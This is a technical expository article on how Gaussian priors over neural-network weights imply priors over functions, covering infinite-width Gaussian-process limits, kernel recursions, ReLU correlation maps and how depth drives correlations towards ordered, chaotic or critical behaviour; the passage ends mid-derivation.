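# Gaussian priors on neural network weights and how depth changes the functions they imply

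## How random weights define a random function

A neural network is a function that computes an output f(x) from an input x through a sequence of layers. The input is typically a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The network's adjustable numbers are called weights, and training means choosing weights that fit some data. A Gaussian prior treats every weight, before any data arrive, as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. The weights determine which function the network computes, so random weights give a random function, and a prior on weights implies a prior on functions. Adding layers changes the prior on functions even if the distribution of each weight stays the same.

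In a feed-forward network, the simplest kind, signals travel in only one direction. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the signals from the layer below, called its pre-activation, and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise; early work mostly used S-shaped curves such as tanh. The last layer computes another weighted sum without applying an activation function. The depth L is the number of layers of weights, so a network of depth L has L − 1 hidden layers, and the width m is the number of units in a hidden layer. A network of depth 1 is a linear function of its input. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to each sum. Each bias has its own Gaussian prior and otherwise behaves like another weight.

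### The prior on functions

Drawing all the weights once and holding them fixed makes the network an ordinary function of its input. If the input is one-dimensional, this function is a curve, and a second draw gives a different curve. Neal (2012) plots such curves for networks with one hidden layer in a set of lecture slides, *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, and shows how each part of the weight prior affects them. In a wide network, the spread of the input weights determines how wiggly the curve is, and the spread of the hidden biases determines the range of inputs over which it wiggles. The spread of the output weights sets the vertical scale.

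The function prior is the distribution of these curves. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the probability of a set of functions as the probability that weights drawn from the weight prior give a network that computes a function in that set. Some papers call this the prior predictive distribution, including *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2021).

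The two priors need separate names because the map from weights to functions is many-to-one. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, illustrate this with a very small network. In its simplest version it computes w₁w₂x, a straight line through the origin with slope w₁w₂. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the line unchanged, as does flipping both signs. With more hidden units, swapping two units along with their weights also leaves the function unchanged. A Gaussian prior gives the doubled-and-halved weights a different density from the original ones, even though both fit any data equally well.

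A statement about a single weight, such as "it probably lies between −2 and 2", expresses no belief about the problem the network has to solve. The statistician Radford Neal (1994) wrote that the prior on the weights "lacks any direct meaning" and that what matters is the prior on functions it implies. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, take the same position and add that the distribution over functions controls how well a model generalises to new data.

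### Bayes' rule, weight decay and the start of training

Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. The posterior density of a weight setting is proportional to its prior density times its likelihood, which is the probability that the network with those weights assigns to the observed targets. A Bayesian network predicts by averaging over all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Hron and colleagues obtained exact samples from the posterior for a small data set by drawing weights from the prior and keeping each draw with a probability proportional to its likelihood. The likelihood depends on the weights only through the network's outputs at the training inputs. Williams used this fact in *Computing with Infinite Networks* to integrate the weights out of the prediction formula, leaving an expression in the joint prior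 distribution of the outputs at the training inputs and the new input. Two networks with the same joint distribution and the same likelihood therefore make identical predictions, even if their weights differ.

Weight decay, which is standard in non-Bayesian training, favours small weights by adding a multiple λ of the sum of squared weights to the loss. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a negative square plus a constant, so maximising the posterior density under a prior with variance τ² is the same as minimising the loss (here the negative log-likelihood) with weight decay of strength λ = 1/(2τ²), as Kobialka and colleagues set out. The equivalence covers only the peak of the posterior, not the averaging over other weights. How the penalty affects functions depends on the architecture. With τ = 1, the penalty for a slope β is β²/2 in the one-weight network wx. In w₁w₂x, the smallest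 penalty for the same slope is |β|, reached when both weights have size √|β|. For a slope of 10, the penalty is 50 in the shallow network and 10 in the deeper one. For a slope of 0.1, it is 0.005 in the shallow network and 0.1 in the deeper one. Adding a second layer therefore lowers the penalty on steep lines and raises it on nearly flat ones.

Training also usually starts from random Gaussian weights. The language model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) was initialised by drawing every parameter from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a normal distribution cut off at three standard deviations, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√d, where d is the width of the model. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021) reinterpret the initialisation distribution as the Bayesian prior.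 *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) also defines the prior probability of a function as the probability that a network expresses it before any optimisation. Training then changes one draw step by step, whereas Bayes' rule reweights all of them, but any fact about the function prior is also a fact about freshly initialised networks.

### Neal's limit for one hidden layer

For most networks the function prior has no simple formula. Neal found in 1994 that it acquires one when a single hidden layer becomes very wide. The network is

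f(x) = b + v₁h(x; u₁) + v₂h(x; u₂) + … + vₘh(x; uₘ),

where h(x; uⱼ) is the output of hidden unit j, uⱼ stands for that unit's incoming weights and bias, vⱼ is the weight that carries its signal to the output, and b is the output bias. All of them are independent Gaussians with mean zero.

If each output weight vⱼ had the same variance at every width, the variance of the sum would grow in proportion to the number of hidden units, m, and a very wide network would produce very large outputs. Neal therefore gives each vⱼ the variance ω²/m, where ω² is a constant. In the lecture slides, the standard deviation of the output weights is 4 for a network with one hidden unit and 4/√100 = 0.4 for a network with a hundred.

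For a fixed input x, the terms vⱼh(x; uⱼ) are independent because no two hidden units share a weight. They have the same distribution, with mean zero, and each contributes 1/m of a total variance that stays fixed as m grows. By the central limit theorem, f(x) therefore approaches a Gaussian distribution as m grows, whatever the distribution of the individual terms. The same reasoning works for several inputs at once. Each hidden unit contributes a list of numbers, one per input. The numbers in a list are dependent because they come from the same unit, but the lists from different units are independent, so by the multivariate version of the theorem their sum becomes jointly Gaussian. Neal's limit is therefore a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

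The covariance of the outputs at two inputs, called the kernel, follows in one line:

K(x, x′) = s² + ω² E[h(x; u) h(x′; u)].

Here s² is the variance of the output bias, and the expectation is over the incoming weights u of one hidden unit. Products of two different units average to zero because their output weights are independent with mean zero. The m remaining terms each carry a factor ω²/m, so together they contribute a single factor of ω². This formula is exact at every width, but the distribution over functions becomes Gaussian only in the infinite-width limit.

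The number of hidden units a network needs before it behaves like its Gaussian process limit depends on the problem. Williams expected the distance from the limit to shrink as 1/√m, where m is the number of hidden units, and compared finite networks of S-shaped units with the corresponding Gaussian process on data drawn from that process. Roughly speaking, the networks needed hundreds of hidden units to perform like the Gaussian process, though ten seemed to be enough for some samples.

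Neal was partly responding to the conventional wisdom that a network with too many units for its data would overfit. If the prior on functions tends to a sensible limit as units are added, the modeller need not keep the network small to avoid overfitting. Williams made the Bayesian case more bluntly, arguing that a model should reflect one's understanding of the problem regardless of the size of the data set.

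The argument requires the output weights to be independent. If the modeller does not know the right variance for these weights and draws it at random too, once for the whole layer, the weights share a random scale and are no longer independent. Williams points out that the central limit theorem then no longer applies. If the variance follows an inverse gamma distribution, for example, the weights jointly follow a multivariate t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) deliberately studies networks with dependent weights, partly because the link with Gaussian processes had exposed limitations of the independent Gaussian prior. Neal also considered output weights with non-Gaussian stable distributions and, briefly, networks with several hidden layers.

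### What a kernel determines

A Gaussian process with mean zero is completely determined by its kernel K. The value K(x, x) is the variance of the function at x. If K(x, x′) is nearly as large as the variances at x and x′, the function takes similar values at those two inputs. Neal's slides show samples from processes with the kernels exp(−(x − x′)²) and exp(−25(x − x′)²). Correlation under the second kernel falls off over a fifth of the distance, so its samples wiggle correspondingly faster.

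Predictions can be computed with linear algebra. Let y be the vector of observed targets, C their covariance matrix (the kernel at every pair of training inputs, plus the noise variance on the diagonal), k the vector of covariances between the new target and the observed ones, and v the prior variance of the new target. The prediction is Gaussian, with mean kᵀC⁻¹y and variance v − kᵀC⁻¹k. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed targets, but the variance does not depend on their values, so a surprising observation leaves the same variance as an expected one. For n training examples, the calculation takes time of order n³, which does not depend on the number of hidden units. For this reason, Williams remarked that infinite networks may be easier to compute with than finite ones.

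Neal had proved that the limit exists but had not worked out the kernel for particular activation functions. Williams did so for two. For hidden units that apply the error function, an S-shaped curve close to tanh, the expectation over one unit is

(2/π) arcsin[ 2x̃ᵀΣx̃′ / √((1 + 2x̃ᵀΣx̃)(1 + 2x̃′ᵀΣx̃′)) ],

where x̃ is the input with a 1 placed in front for the bias and Σ is the covariance matrix of the incoming weights. With equal variances on the input weights, and for inputs far from the origin, this is close to 1 − 2θ/π, with θ the angle between the two inputs. Two inputs in the same direction give 1, and opposite ones give −1, because a random S-curve is usually high on one side and low on the other. For bell-shaped hidden units Williams obtained a kernel that falls off with the distance between the inputs, multiplied by a factor that fades away from the origin. The choice of activation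 function and weight variances therefore already fixes a good deal about the functions, before depth has entered at all.

### Four ways for two function priors to be alike

Whether a deep network "has the same prior" as a shallow one depends on what one compares. One can compare the distribution of a single output f(x), the covariance of the outputs at two inputs, or the joint distribution of the outputs at many inputs. One can also update both priors on the same data and compare the predictions.

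Two random functions can have the same output distribution at every input but different covariances between outputs. For example, if w is standard normal, wx and w|x| are both normal with mean 0 and variance x² at each input x. But the outputs at 1 and −1 have covariance −1 for wx, which is a straight line, and +1 for w|x|, which is a V.

Two priors over functions can have the same covariance but different joint distributions, unless both are Gaussian processes with the same mean. A minimal example involving depth compares wx, a network of depth 1, with w₁w₂x, a network of depth 2 with one hidden unit and no nonlinearity. Give every weight an independent standard normal prior. Then w and w₁w₂ both have mean 0 and variance 1, since the expectation of w₁²w₂² is 1 × 1, so both networks have mean 0 and covariance xx′ at any pair of inputs x and x′. But the fourth moment of w is 3, while that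 of w₁w₂ is 3 × 3 = 9. At x = 1, the kurtosis (the fourth moment divided by the squared variance) is therefore 3 for the shallow network, as for every Gaussian, and 9 for the deeper one.

The density of the slope w₁w₂ is a Bessel function, a special case of the formulas that Noci and colleagues derive for networks of any depth. It has an infinitely high peak at zero, and its tails fall roughly as e^(−|β|), more slowly than the Gaussian's e^(−β²/2). The slope is within 0.1 of zero about 22% of the time, compared with 8% for w, and larger than 3 in absolute value about 2% of the time, compared with 0.27%. This happens because, for a fixed w₁, w₁w₂ is Gaussian with standard deviation |w₁|, so the function prior is a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives the output of a deep ReLU network in the same form, as a mixture of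 normal distributions with different scales, leaving aside the chance that the network outputs exactly zero.

The predictions also differ. Suppose we observe a single target y at x = 1, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Under wx, the posterior mean of the slope is y/2. Under w₁w₂x, it is about 0.28y when y is close to zero and about 8.9 when y is 10, compared with 5 for the shallow network. With the deeper prior, a small y is mostly attributed to noise and a large y mostly to the slope. If the observation had no noise, both networks would give a slope of exactly y, so sufficiently informative data can make the predictions agree even though the priors differ.

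Two priors give the same predictions if their joint distributions of outputs are exactly the same, but not necessarily if they are only close. Hron and colleagues proved that if the function priors of increasingly wide networks converge to a limit, the posteriors converge to the posterior of that limit, for any continuous and bounded likelihood. The predictive mean and variance may still not converge, because very rare but very large outputs can shift an average while hardly changing the distribution. For them to converge, the corresponding averages under the prior must converge too. In their experiment with networks of depth 4 and widths of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the posterior mean and covariance approached those of the Gaussian process as the width grew.

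Width has the same effect on the two-weight example. If m linear units replace its one hidden unit and each output weight has variance 1/m, the kurtosis at depth 2 becomes 3(m + 2)/m by the formula of Noci and colleagues. The kurtosis is then 9 for one unit, 3.6 for ten and 3.06 for a hundred.

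## Wide networks of fixed depth: the covariance, layer by layer

Neal's limit for one hidden layer relies on the output being a sum of independent terms. With a second hidden layer, the terms are no longer independent. All second-layer units receive the same first-layer signals, so a draw of the weights that makes those signals large tends to make every second-layer pre-activation large too. The pre-activations are still uncorrelated, because each unit has its own incoming weights with mean zero. Networks with any fixed number of hidden layers nevertheless have a Gaussian process limit, which *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) derived under different assumptions about how the widths grow.

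### Why the limit survives extra layers

Lee and colleagues make the hidden layers infinitely wide one at a time, starting next to the input. Once the first hidden layer is infinitely wide, the pre-activations in the second are jointly Gaussian by Neal's argument. Since they also have zero covariance with one another, they are independent. Applying the activation function to each separately keeps them independent, so every pre-activation in the third hidden layer is again a sum of independent, identically distributed terms. Widening the second hidden layer makes these sums Gaussian, and the same step repeats up to the output.

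Matthews and colleagues point out that in a real network, where every layer has finite width, the pre-activations entering a layer are only approximately Gaussian, and how quickly they approach the limit could in principle affect the layers above. Their theorem therefore lets all the hidden layers grow together. The number of layers stays fixed and each width must increase strictly along the sequence of networks, but different layers may grow at very different rates, such as n, n² and n³. Instead of independence, the proof relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the units of a layer leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

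The theorem also requires a continuous activation function φ that grows no faster than linearly, meaning |φ(u)| ≤ c + a|u| for some constants c and a. ReLU and tanh qualify. The condition excludes functions that create heavy tails, such as one that turns a normal variable into a Cauchy variable, which has no mean. The theorem covers countably many inputs, so it doesn't establish whether properties such as continuity carry over to the limit. *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (Favaro, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) gives a stronger version, drawn from several earlier papers, in which the whole random function converges, along with its derivatives if the activation function is smooth enough.

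Lee and colleagues give a shorter derivation for Gaussian weights in an appendix. If the signals in one hidden layer are fixed, each pre-activation in the next layer is a sum of fixed numbers with Gaussian weights, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. Its covariance between two inputs depends on the layer below only through the product of a unit's signals at those inputs, averaged over the layer's m units. This average is random because it depends on the weights further down, but its fluctuations shrink as 1/√m. As the layers widen, the averages converge to fixed values, regardless of the order in which the widths go to infinity. The outputs of a finite network therefore follow a mixture of Gaussians with different covariances, which becomes a single Gaussian in the limit.

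### The kernel recursion

Let each weight above the first layer have variance ω²/m and each bias variance s², as in Neal's network. Give the first-layer weights variance ω²/d, where d is the number of input coordinates. Write K_ℓ for the covariance of the pre-activations after ℓ layers of weights, so that K_L is the kernel of the output. The first layer is linear, which gives

K₁(x, x′) = s² + ω² (x · x′)/d.

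Each further layer applies the same rule:

K_{ℓ+1}(x, x′) = s² + ω² E[φ(z) φ(z′)],

where z and z′ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances K_ℓ(x, x) and K_ℓ(x′, x′), and covariance K_ℓ(x, x′). For each pair of inputs, a layer passes on just two variances and a covariance. If the expectation has no closed form, Lee and colleagues tabulate it once on a grid of variances and correlations and then interpolate, so an extra layer costs one look-up per pair of inputs.

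For ReLU the expectation does have a closed form, which Cho and Saul published in 2009. Picture z and z′ as the projections of a single two-dimensional Gaussian vector onto two directions separated by an angle θ, where cos θ is their correlation. Both projections are positive only if the vector points into an arc of π − θ radians, and outside that arc the product of the two ReLU signals is zero. Averaging the product over the arc gives

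E[φ(z) φ(z′)] = (1/2π) √(K_ℓ(x, x) K_ℓ(x′, x′)) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ].

He scaling sets ω² = 2 and leaves out the biases. If x and x′ are the same input, θ is zero, the bracket equals π and the expectation is half the variance. The factor of 2 restores it, so the variance stays the same from layer to layer. For two inputs of equal norm, dividing by that variance leaves a rule for the correlation alone. If the correlation at one layer is u, at the next it is

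(1/π)[u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)].

This is the correlation map for ReLU. At L = 1, the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the inputs, and each hidden layer applies the map once.

| Correlation of the outputs at two inputs | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite inputs | −1 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.605 |
| Orthogonal inputs | 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.605 | 0.681 |
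| Inputs with cosine 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.931 |

Orthogonal inputs become correlated after the first step because ReLU outputs are never negative. At L = 1 the two pre-activations of a hidden unit are independent, but their ReLU outputs both have a positive mean. With unit variance that mean is 1/√(2π), and the product of the two means, doubled by He scaling, gives a correlation of 1/π, or 0.318. Opposite inputs reach a correlation of zero at L = 2, because no ReLU unit without a bias is active for both, and then follow the orthogonal pair one layer behind. The correlation changes much more slowly for pairs that are already highly correlated, but for every pair of distinct inputs it tends to 1 as depth goes to infinity.

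All five of these wide networks are Gaussian processes, and with matching first-layer scales they give the same normal distribution to the output at any single input. Their predictions still differ, because a single observation changes the prediction at an orthogonal input more in the deeper networks. Suppose the prior variance is 1 at two orthogonal inputs, and we observe a target y at the first without noise. The predicted mean at the second input is the correlation times y, and the remaining variance is 1 minus the squared correlation. At L = 1 the observation has no effect, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. At L = 2 the mean is 0.318y and the variance is 0.90, and at L = 5 they are 0.681y and 0.54.

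The change in correlation depends on the nonlinearity. In a linear network, φ(z) = z, without biases, each layer only multiplies the kernel by ω². With ω² = 1, wide linear networks of every depth therefore have the same limiting prior as a network of depth 1, but wide ReLU networks have a different covariance at each depth.

### Output size

Each layer above the first multiplies the variance of the pre-activations by a factor that depends on the variance of its weights, and He scaling sets this factor to 1. A ReLU halves the mean square of a signal whose distribution is symmetric about zero, as every pre-activation's is. A weighted sum of m ReLU outputs, with weights of variance v, therefore has mv/2 times the variance of the pre-activations below. Setting v = 2t²/m makes this factor t². For an input of norm 1, first-layer weights of variance 1 and no biases, Noci and colleagues find that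 the output variance at any width is exactly the product of the L − 1 factors t², one for each layer above the first.

Small departures from t² = 1 compound with depth. At L = 51, the output variance is a product of 50 factors. It is about 117 if each factor is 1.1 and about 0.005 if each is 0.9. The seemingly neutral choice of drawing every weight from N(0, 1) is a far larger departure, because it makes every factor m/2 and the output variance (m/2)^(L−1). With m = 100, the variance is 50 at L = 2, 2,500 at L = 3 and 125,000 at L = 4, where the standard deviation is about 354.

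Such a prior is hard to defend for regression with targets of ordinary size. If we treat the network as a Gaussian process with L = 4, observing a target of 1 at the first input of the orthogonal pair gives a predicted mean of 0.605 at the second under either scaling. The predictive standard deviation is about 0.8 with He scaling and about 280 with N(0, 1) weights.

Noci and colleagues turn the product formula into a rule for choosing the weight variances, which they call the generalised He prior. Pick a target output variance σ² and numbers a₂, …, a_L that add up to L − 1. Then give the weights in layer i the variance

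(2/m)(σ²)^(aᵢ/(L−1)), for i = 2, …, L.

The product of the factors is σ². If every aᵢ is 1, all layers share the adjustment equally, and σ² = 1 gives ordinary He scaling. For m = 100, L = 4 and a target variance of 8, each layer above the first gets t² = 2, so its weights have variance 0.04. If the last layer takes the whole adjustment instead, the weights in these three layers have variances 0.02, 0.02 and 0.16.

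In a ReLU network without biases, the two choices give the same function prior, even at finite width. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so a positive constant factor can be moved from one layer's weights to another's without changing the function. The weight variances therefore set only the scale of the outputs, which the modeller can correct without changing the correlations. With biases or tanh, the weight variances also affect the correlations, because the influence of a bias depends on the size of the signal it is added to, and tanh is almost linear for small signals and flat for large ones.

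### How close finite networks come

Matthews and colleagues used simulations to measure how far finite networks are from the Gaussian process limit. They drew ten inputs from a four-dimensional normal distribution, passed them through 2,000 random ReLU networks, and compared the outputs with 2,000 draws from the corresponding Gaussian process, repeating each experiment 20 times. They compared the two distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest gap between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions with norm at most 1 in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions to which a given kernel assigns a finite norm. The discrepancy fell as the networks widened at every depth. Deeper networks had a larger discrepancy at a fixed width, and their discrepancy fell more slowly as width increased.

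They also tried networks whose layers widen towards the output, for example with 50, 100 and 150 units, and networks that narrow in the same proportions. Both converged faster than networks with 50 units in every layer, which is unsurprising given their extra units.

This experiment probably understates the effect of depth under He scaling. The weights had variance 0.8 divided by the width of the layer below, and the biases had variance 0.2. A ReLU layer with those weights passes on only 40% of the variance it receives, so it damps the random fluctuations from earlier layers. He scaling does not damp them, so they accumulate.

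The same researchers compared the posteriors of finite networks and Gaussian processes, using networks of depth 4 with 50 units per hidden layer and weight variances corrected to prevent the loss of signal. The two agreed closely on five of six small data sets. On the sixth, which concerned the drag of yacht hulls and had the most input dimensions (six), the finite network gave clearly better predictions. Larger tests were impractical because sampling the network's posterior for a one-dimensional problem with 100 data points took 44 hours on ten processor cores, compared with seconds for the Gaussian process.

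Theorems give rates of convergence that simulations cannot, using several measures of distance between distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and convex distance is the largest such difference over convex sets. Wasserstein distances measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

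Basteri and Trevisan gave the first bound for deep networks with Gaussian weights, in the 2-Wasserstein distance. As Celli (2026) explains in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, the bound is a sum of one term per hidden layer, each proportional to 1/√m for a layer of width m. Each term is also multiplied by a constant factor for every hidden layer above it. For ReLU with He scaling this factor is √2, so in a network with ten hidden layers the first layer's term is multiplied by about 23, as well as by constants that Basteri and Trevisan left unspecified. *Normal approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* (2023) extends the 1/√m rate to the convex distance and to activation functions with jumps.

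The true rate at fixed depth is faster. Favaro and colleagues proved that for a single input the total variation and 1-Wasserstein distances are at most a constant times 1/m. They also proved a matching lower bound, so no faster rate is possible for any network with a hidden layer. For several inputs they proved only a 1/√m bound, in the convex distance, and conjectured that 1/m was correct. Trevisan then proved 1/m in the 2-Wasserstein distance, and Celli describes a 2025 proof of the same rate in total variation, which settles the conjecture. For the whole function over a continuous range of inputs, the bound of Favaro and colleagues for ReLU and smooth activation functions shrinks only as m^(−1/8).

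These results treat depth as fixed, and its effect is mostly contained in unspecified constants. Celli makes the constants explicit and also allows non-Gaussian weights, but the rate is slower, at 1/√m. The general bound guarantees convergence as long as the number of hidden layers grows no faster than the cube root of log₂ m. Taken literally, this condition allows barely two hidden layers at a width of a million. That limit comes more from the generality of the proof than from how networks behave. For ReLU with He scaling, Gaussian weights and a single input, Celli obtains a bound of order √((L − 1)/m), which is useful for much deeper networks.

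Other recent work goes beyond Gaussian weights. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a 1-Wasserstein bound for several inputs without requiring the limiting covariance matrix to be invertible. The bound's exponent shrinks quickly with depth. Even if the weights have finite moments of every order, it is close to 1/6 with one hidden layer and 1/36 with two. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives explicit 2-Wasserstein bounds for general weights. The limit is Gaussian in all these cases because of the width, and would still be Gaussian with, say, a uniform prior on the weights.

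For Gaussian weights, a correction can replace the limit instead of merely bounding the distance to it. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, multiply the Gaussian density by a polynomial that accounts for the fourth moments of the outputs. At fixed depth this reduces the total variation error from order 1/m to order 1/m², for several inputs and outputs at once. For one input to a ReLU network with He scaling and unit output variance, the corrected density is

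(1/√(2π)) e^(−x²/2) [1 + (κ/24)(x⁴ − 6x² + 3)], with κ = 3[(1 + 5/m)^(L−1) − 1].

Here κ is the amount by which the kurtosis exceeds the Gaussian value of 3. Nica and Ortmann checked the formula against almost 17 million simulated networks of width 100 at each of three depths, L = 3, 5 and 9. The departure from the Gaussian grew with depth, and the corrected density fitted the simulations better.

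Integrating the absolute value of the correction gives an estimate of the total variation distance from the Gaussian limit. It is about 0.058κ, or roughly 0.9(L − 1)/m when the depth is small compared with the width. At width 100, the distance is about 0.018 for L = 3, 0.038 for L = 5 and 0.08 for L = 9. For L = 5 at this width, the Gaussian probability of any event involving a single output is therefore off by at most about four percentage points, though the relative error can be large for rare, large outputs. Keeping the distance at 0.01 requires a width of about 90 at L = 2 and about 350 at L = 5.

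## Wide networks as depth grows without limit

In an infinitely wide network, each added layer applies the kernel recursion once more. Repeating such a rule many times usually moves its input towards a fixed point, a value that the rule leaves unchanged, so the fixed points of the recursion determine the prior of a very deep network. The prior remains a Gaussian process at every depth because the width goes to infinity before the depth does.

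### Fixed points of signal size and correlation

Write q for the signal size K_ℓ(x, x), the variance of a pre-activation at one input. Each layer turns q into s² + ω² E[φ(√q Z)²], where Z is standard normal, and a fixed point q* satisfies

q* = s² + ω² E[φ(√q* Z)²].

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues worked out the fixed points of the signal size for tanh networks in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016). Without biases, signals shrink to zero if ω² is below 1 and settle at a positive size if it is above 1. With any bias, there is exactly one stable fixed point, which is positive. The signal size often comes close to this fixed point within four layers, whatever its starting value.

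When the signals of both inputs have size q*, a layer changes their correlation c to

(1/q*) (s² + ω² E[φ(√q* Z) φ(√q* Z′)]),

where Z and Z′ are standard normal with correlation c. This is the correlation map for general variances. It always has a fixed point at c = 1, because identical inputs give identical signals. What happens to inputs that are close but not identical depends on the slope of the map at that point,

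χ = ω² E[φ′(√q* Z)²].

For nearby inputs, each layer multiplies 1 − c by χ. Since 1 − c is proportional to the squared distance between the two signals, each layer also multiplies that squared distance by χ.

### Ordered, chaotic and critical settings

For a nonlinear network and correlations between 0 and 1, the map gets steeper as c increases. If χ is at most 1, its graph therefore lies above the diagonal everywhere below c = 1, and every correlation climbs to 1. If χ exceeds 1, the graph dips below the diagonal just short of c = 1, and correlations settle at a lower fixed point c*. A setting of the variances is ordered if χ < 1, chaotic if χ > 1 and critical if χ = 1. Poole and colleagues describe a competition between the biases, which all inputs share and which make their signals more alike, and large weights combined with the nonlinearity, which drive the signals apart.

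For error-function units with q* = 1, Williams's formula gives the correlation map s² + ω²(2/π) arcsin(2c/3) and χ = 4ω²/(π√5). The table shows how the pre-activation correlation changes with depth for two pairs of inputs, starting from 0.5 and 0.99 at L = 1. The three error-function settings all have q* = 1 and differ only in how they divide the variance between weights and biases. The last row is ReLU with He scaling.

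| Setting | ω² | s² | From 0.5: L = 11 | L = 21 | From 0.99: L = 11 | L = 21 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered, χ = 0.9 | 1.58 | 0.27 | 0.917 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Critical, χ = 1 | 1.76 | 0.18 | 0.810 | 0.887 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 1 |
| Chaotic, χ = 1.1 | 1.93 | 0.10 | 0.624 | 0.665 | 0.976 | 0.945 | 0.695 |
| ReLU, χ = 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.898 | 0.955 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 1 |

In the ordered case, 1 − c eventually shrinks by the factor χ at every layer, which makes it proportional to e^(−L/ξ) with

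ξ = −1/log χ.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, call ξ a depth scale. It is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 99.5 for χ = 0.99, and it goes to infinity as χ approaches 1. In the chaotic case, the distance from c* shrinks by a factor equal to the slope of the map at c*, so that slope replaces χ in the formula. In the chaotic row of the table, that slope is 0.925, which gives a depth scale of 12.9 layers.

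The depth scale also predicts which networks gradient descent can train. Schoenholz and colleagues trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Training worked up to a depth of roughly 6ξ, where the difference between two inputs has shrunk to about e^(−6), or 0.25%, of its initial value. For χ = 0.9 this is 57 layers. They had no explanation for the number six. χ also governs the gradients used in training, which vanish as they pass backwards through the network when χ < 1 and explode when χ > 1.

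### The limiting function priors

In the ordered case the covariance tends to q* for every pair of inputs. Gaussian variables with equal variances and correlation 1 are equal, so the limiting prior puts all its probability on constant functions. The constant is random, with variance q*. In *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) drew functions from ordered ReLU and tanh networks with 20 layers of 300 units, and these functions were already almost flat.

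In the chaotic case, the covariance tends to q* if the two inputs are identical and to c*q* if they are not. The limiting function is a random constant with variance c*q* plus independent noise with variance (1 − c*)q* at every input. Hayou and colleagues point out that this function is discontinuous everywhere. An observation at one input changes the prediction at all others by the same amount, regardless of distance. With many noise-free observations, the prediction at any new input is close to the average of the observed targets.

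At any finite depth, a chaotic tanh network still computes a smooth function, but inputs must be very close together to have strongly correlated outputs. The required distance shrinks roughly as χ^(−L/2). With χ = 1.1, a hundred layers reduce it by a factor of about 117. This is why *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Large Depth Limit* (2019) has to exclude pairs of inputs that start out almost identical from its convergence proof for the chaotic case. In the ordered and critical cases, it proves that correlations converge uniformly over all pairs.

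In critical networks the correlation also converges to 1, but much more slowly. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) therefore advises against variances that make the covariance lose its structure quickly.

The critical variances are exact only at infinite width. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, found that a typical tanh network of finite width needs a larger weight variance to preserve small distances. For s² = 0.05, ω² must increase by about 7.9/m, where m is the width. This formula gives 0.12 at m = 64, compared with 0.14 in simulations. Without the correction, the squared distance between two nearby inputs typically falls to about 8% of its original value over 96 layers at that width, whereas in the infinite-width theory it stays the same. The average squared distance over many networks behaves differently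 from the typical one because a few networks in which the distance grows dominate the average.

### The rate for critical ReLU networks

ReLU has no chaotic case. Its derivative is 1 for half of all pre-activations and 0 for the rest, so χ = ω²/2 whenever the signal size has a positive fixed point. With biases and ω² < 2, the signal size settles and correlations approach 1 exponentially. With ω² > 2, the signals grow without limit and the biases become negligible, but the correlations still approach 1, as Lee and colleagues note. Without biases, the correlation map has slope 1 at c = 1 for every weight variance, including He scaling.

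A slope of 1 says nothing about how fast the correlation approaches 1, so the next term in the expansion of the map is needed. The slope of the ReLU map at correlation u is 1 − arccos(u)/π. Write ε for 1 − u. For small ε, arccos(1 − ε) is close to √(2ε), and integrating the slope from 1 − ε to 1 shows that a layer changes ε to approximately

ε − aε^(3/2), with a = 2√2/(3π) ≈ 0.300.

The calculation becomes simple in terms of 1/√ε. When ε is small, each layer increases this quantity by about a/2, or 0.150. After n hidden layers it is therefore about an/2, and

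1 − c ≈ 4/(a²n²) = 9π²/(2n²) ≈ 44.4/n².

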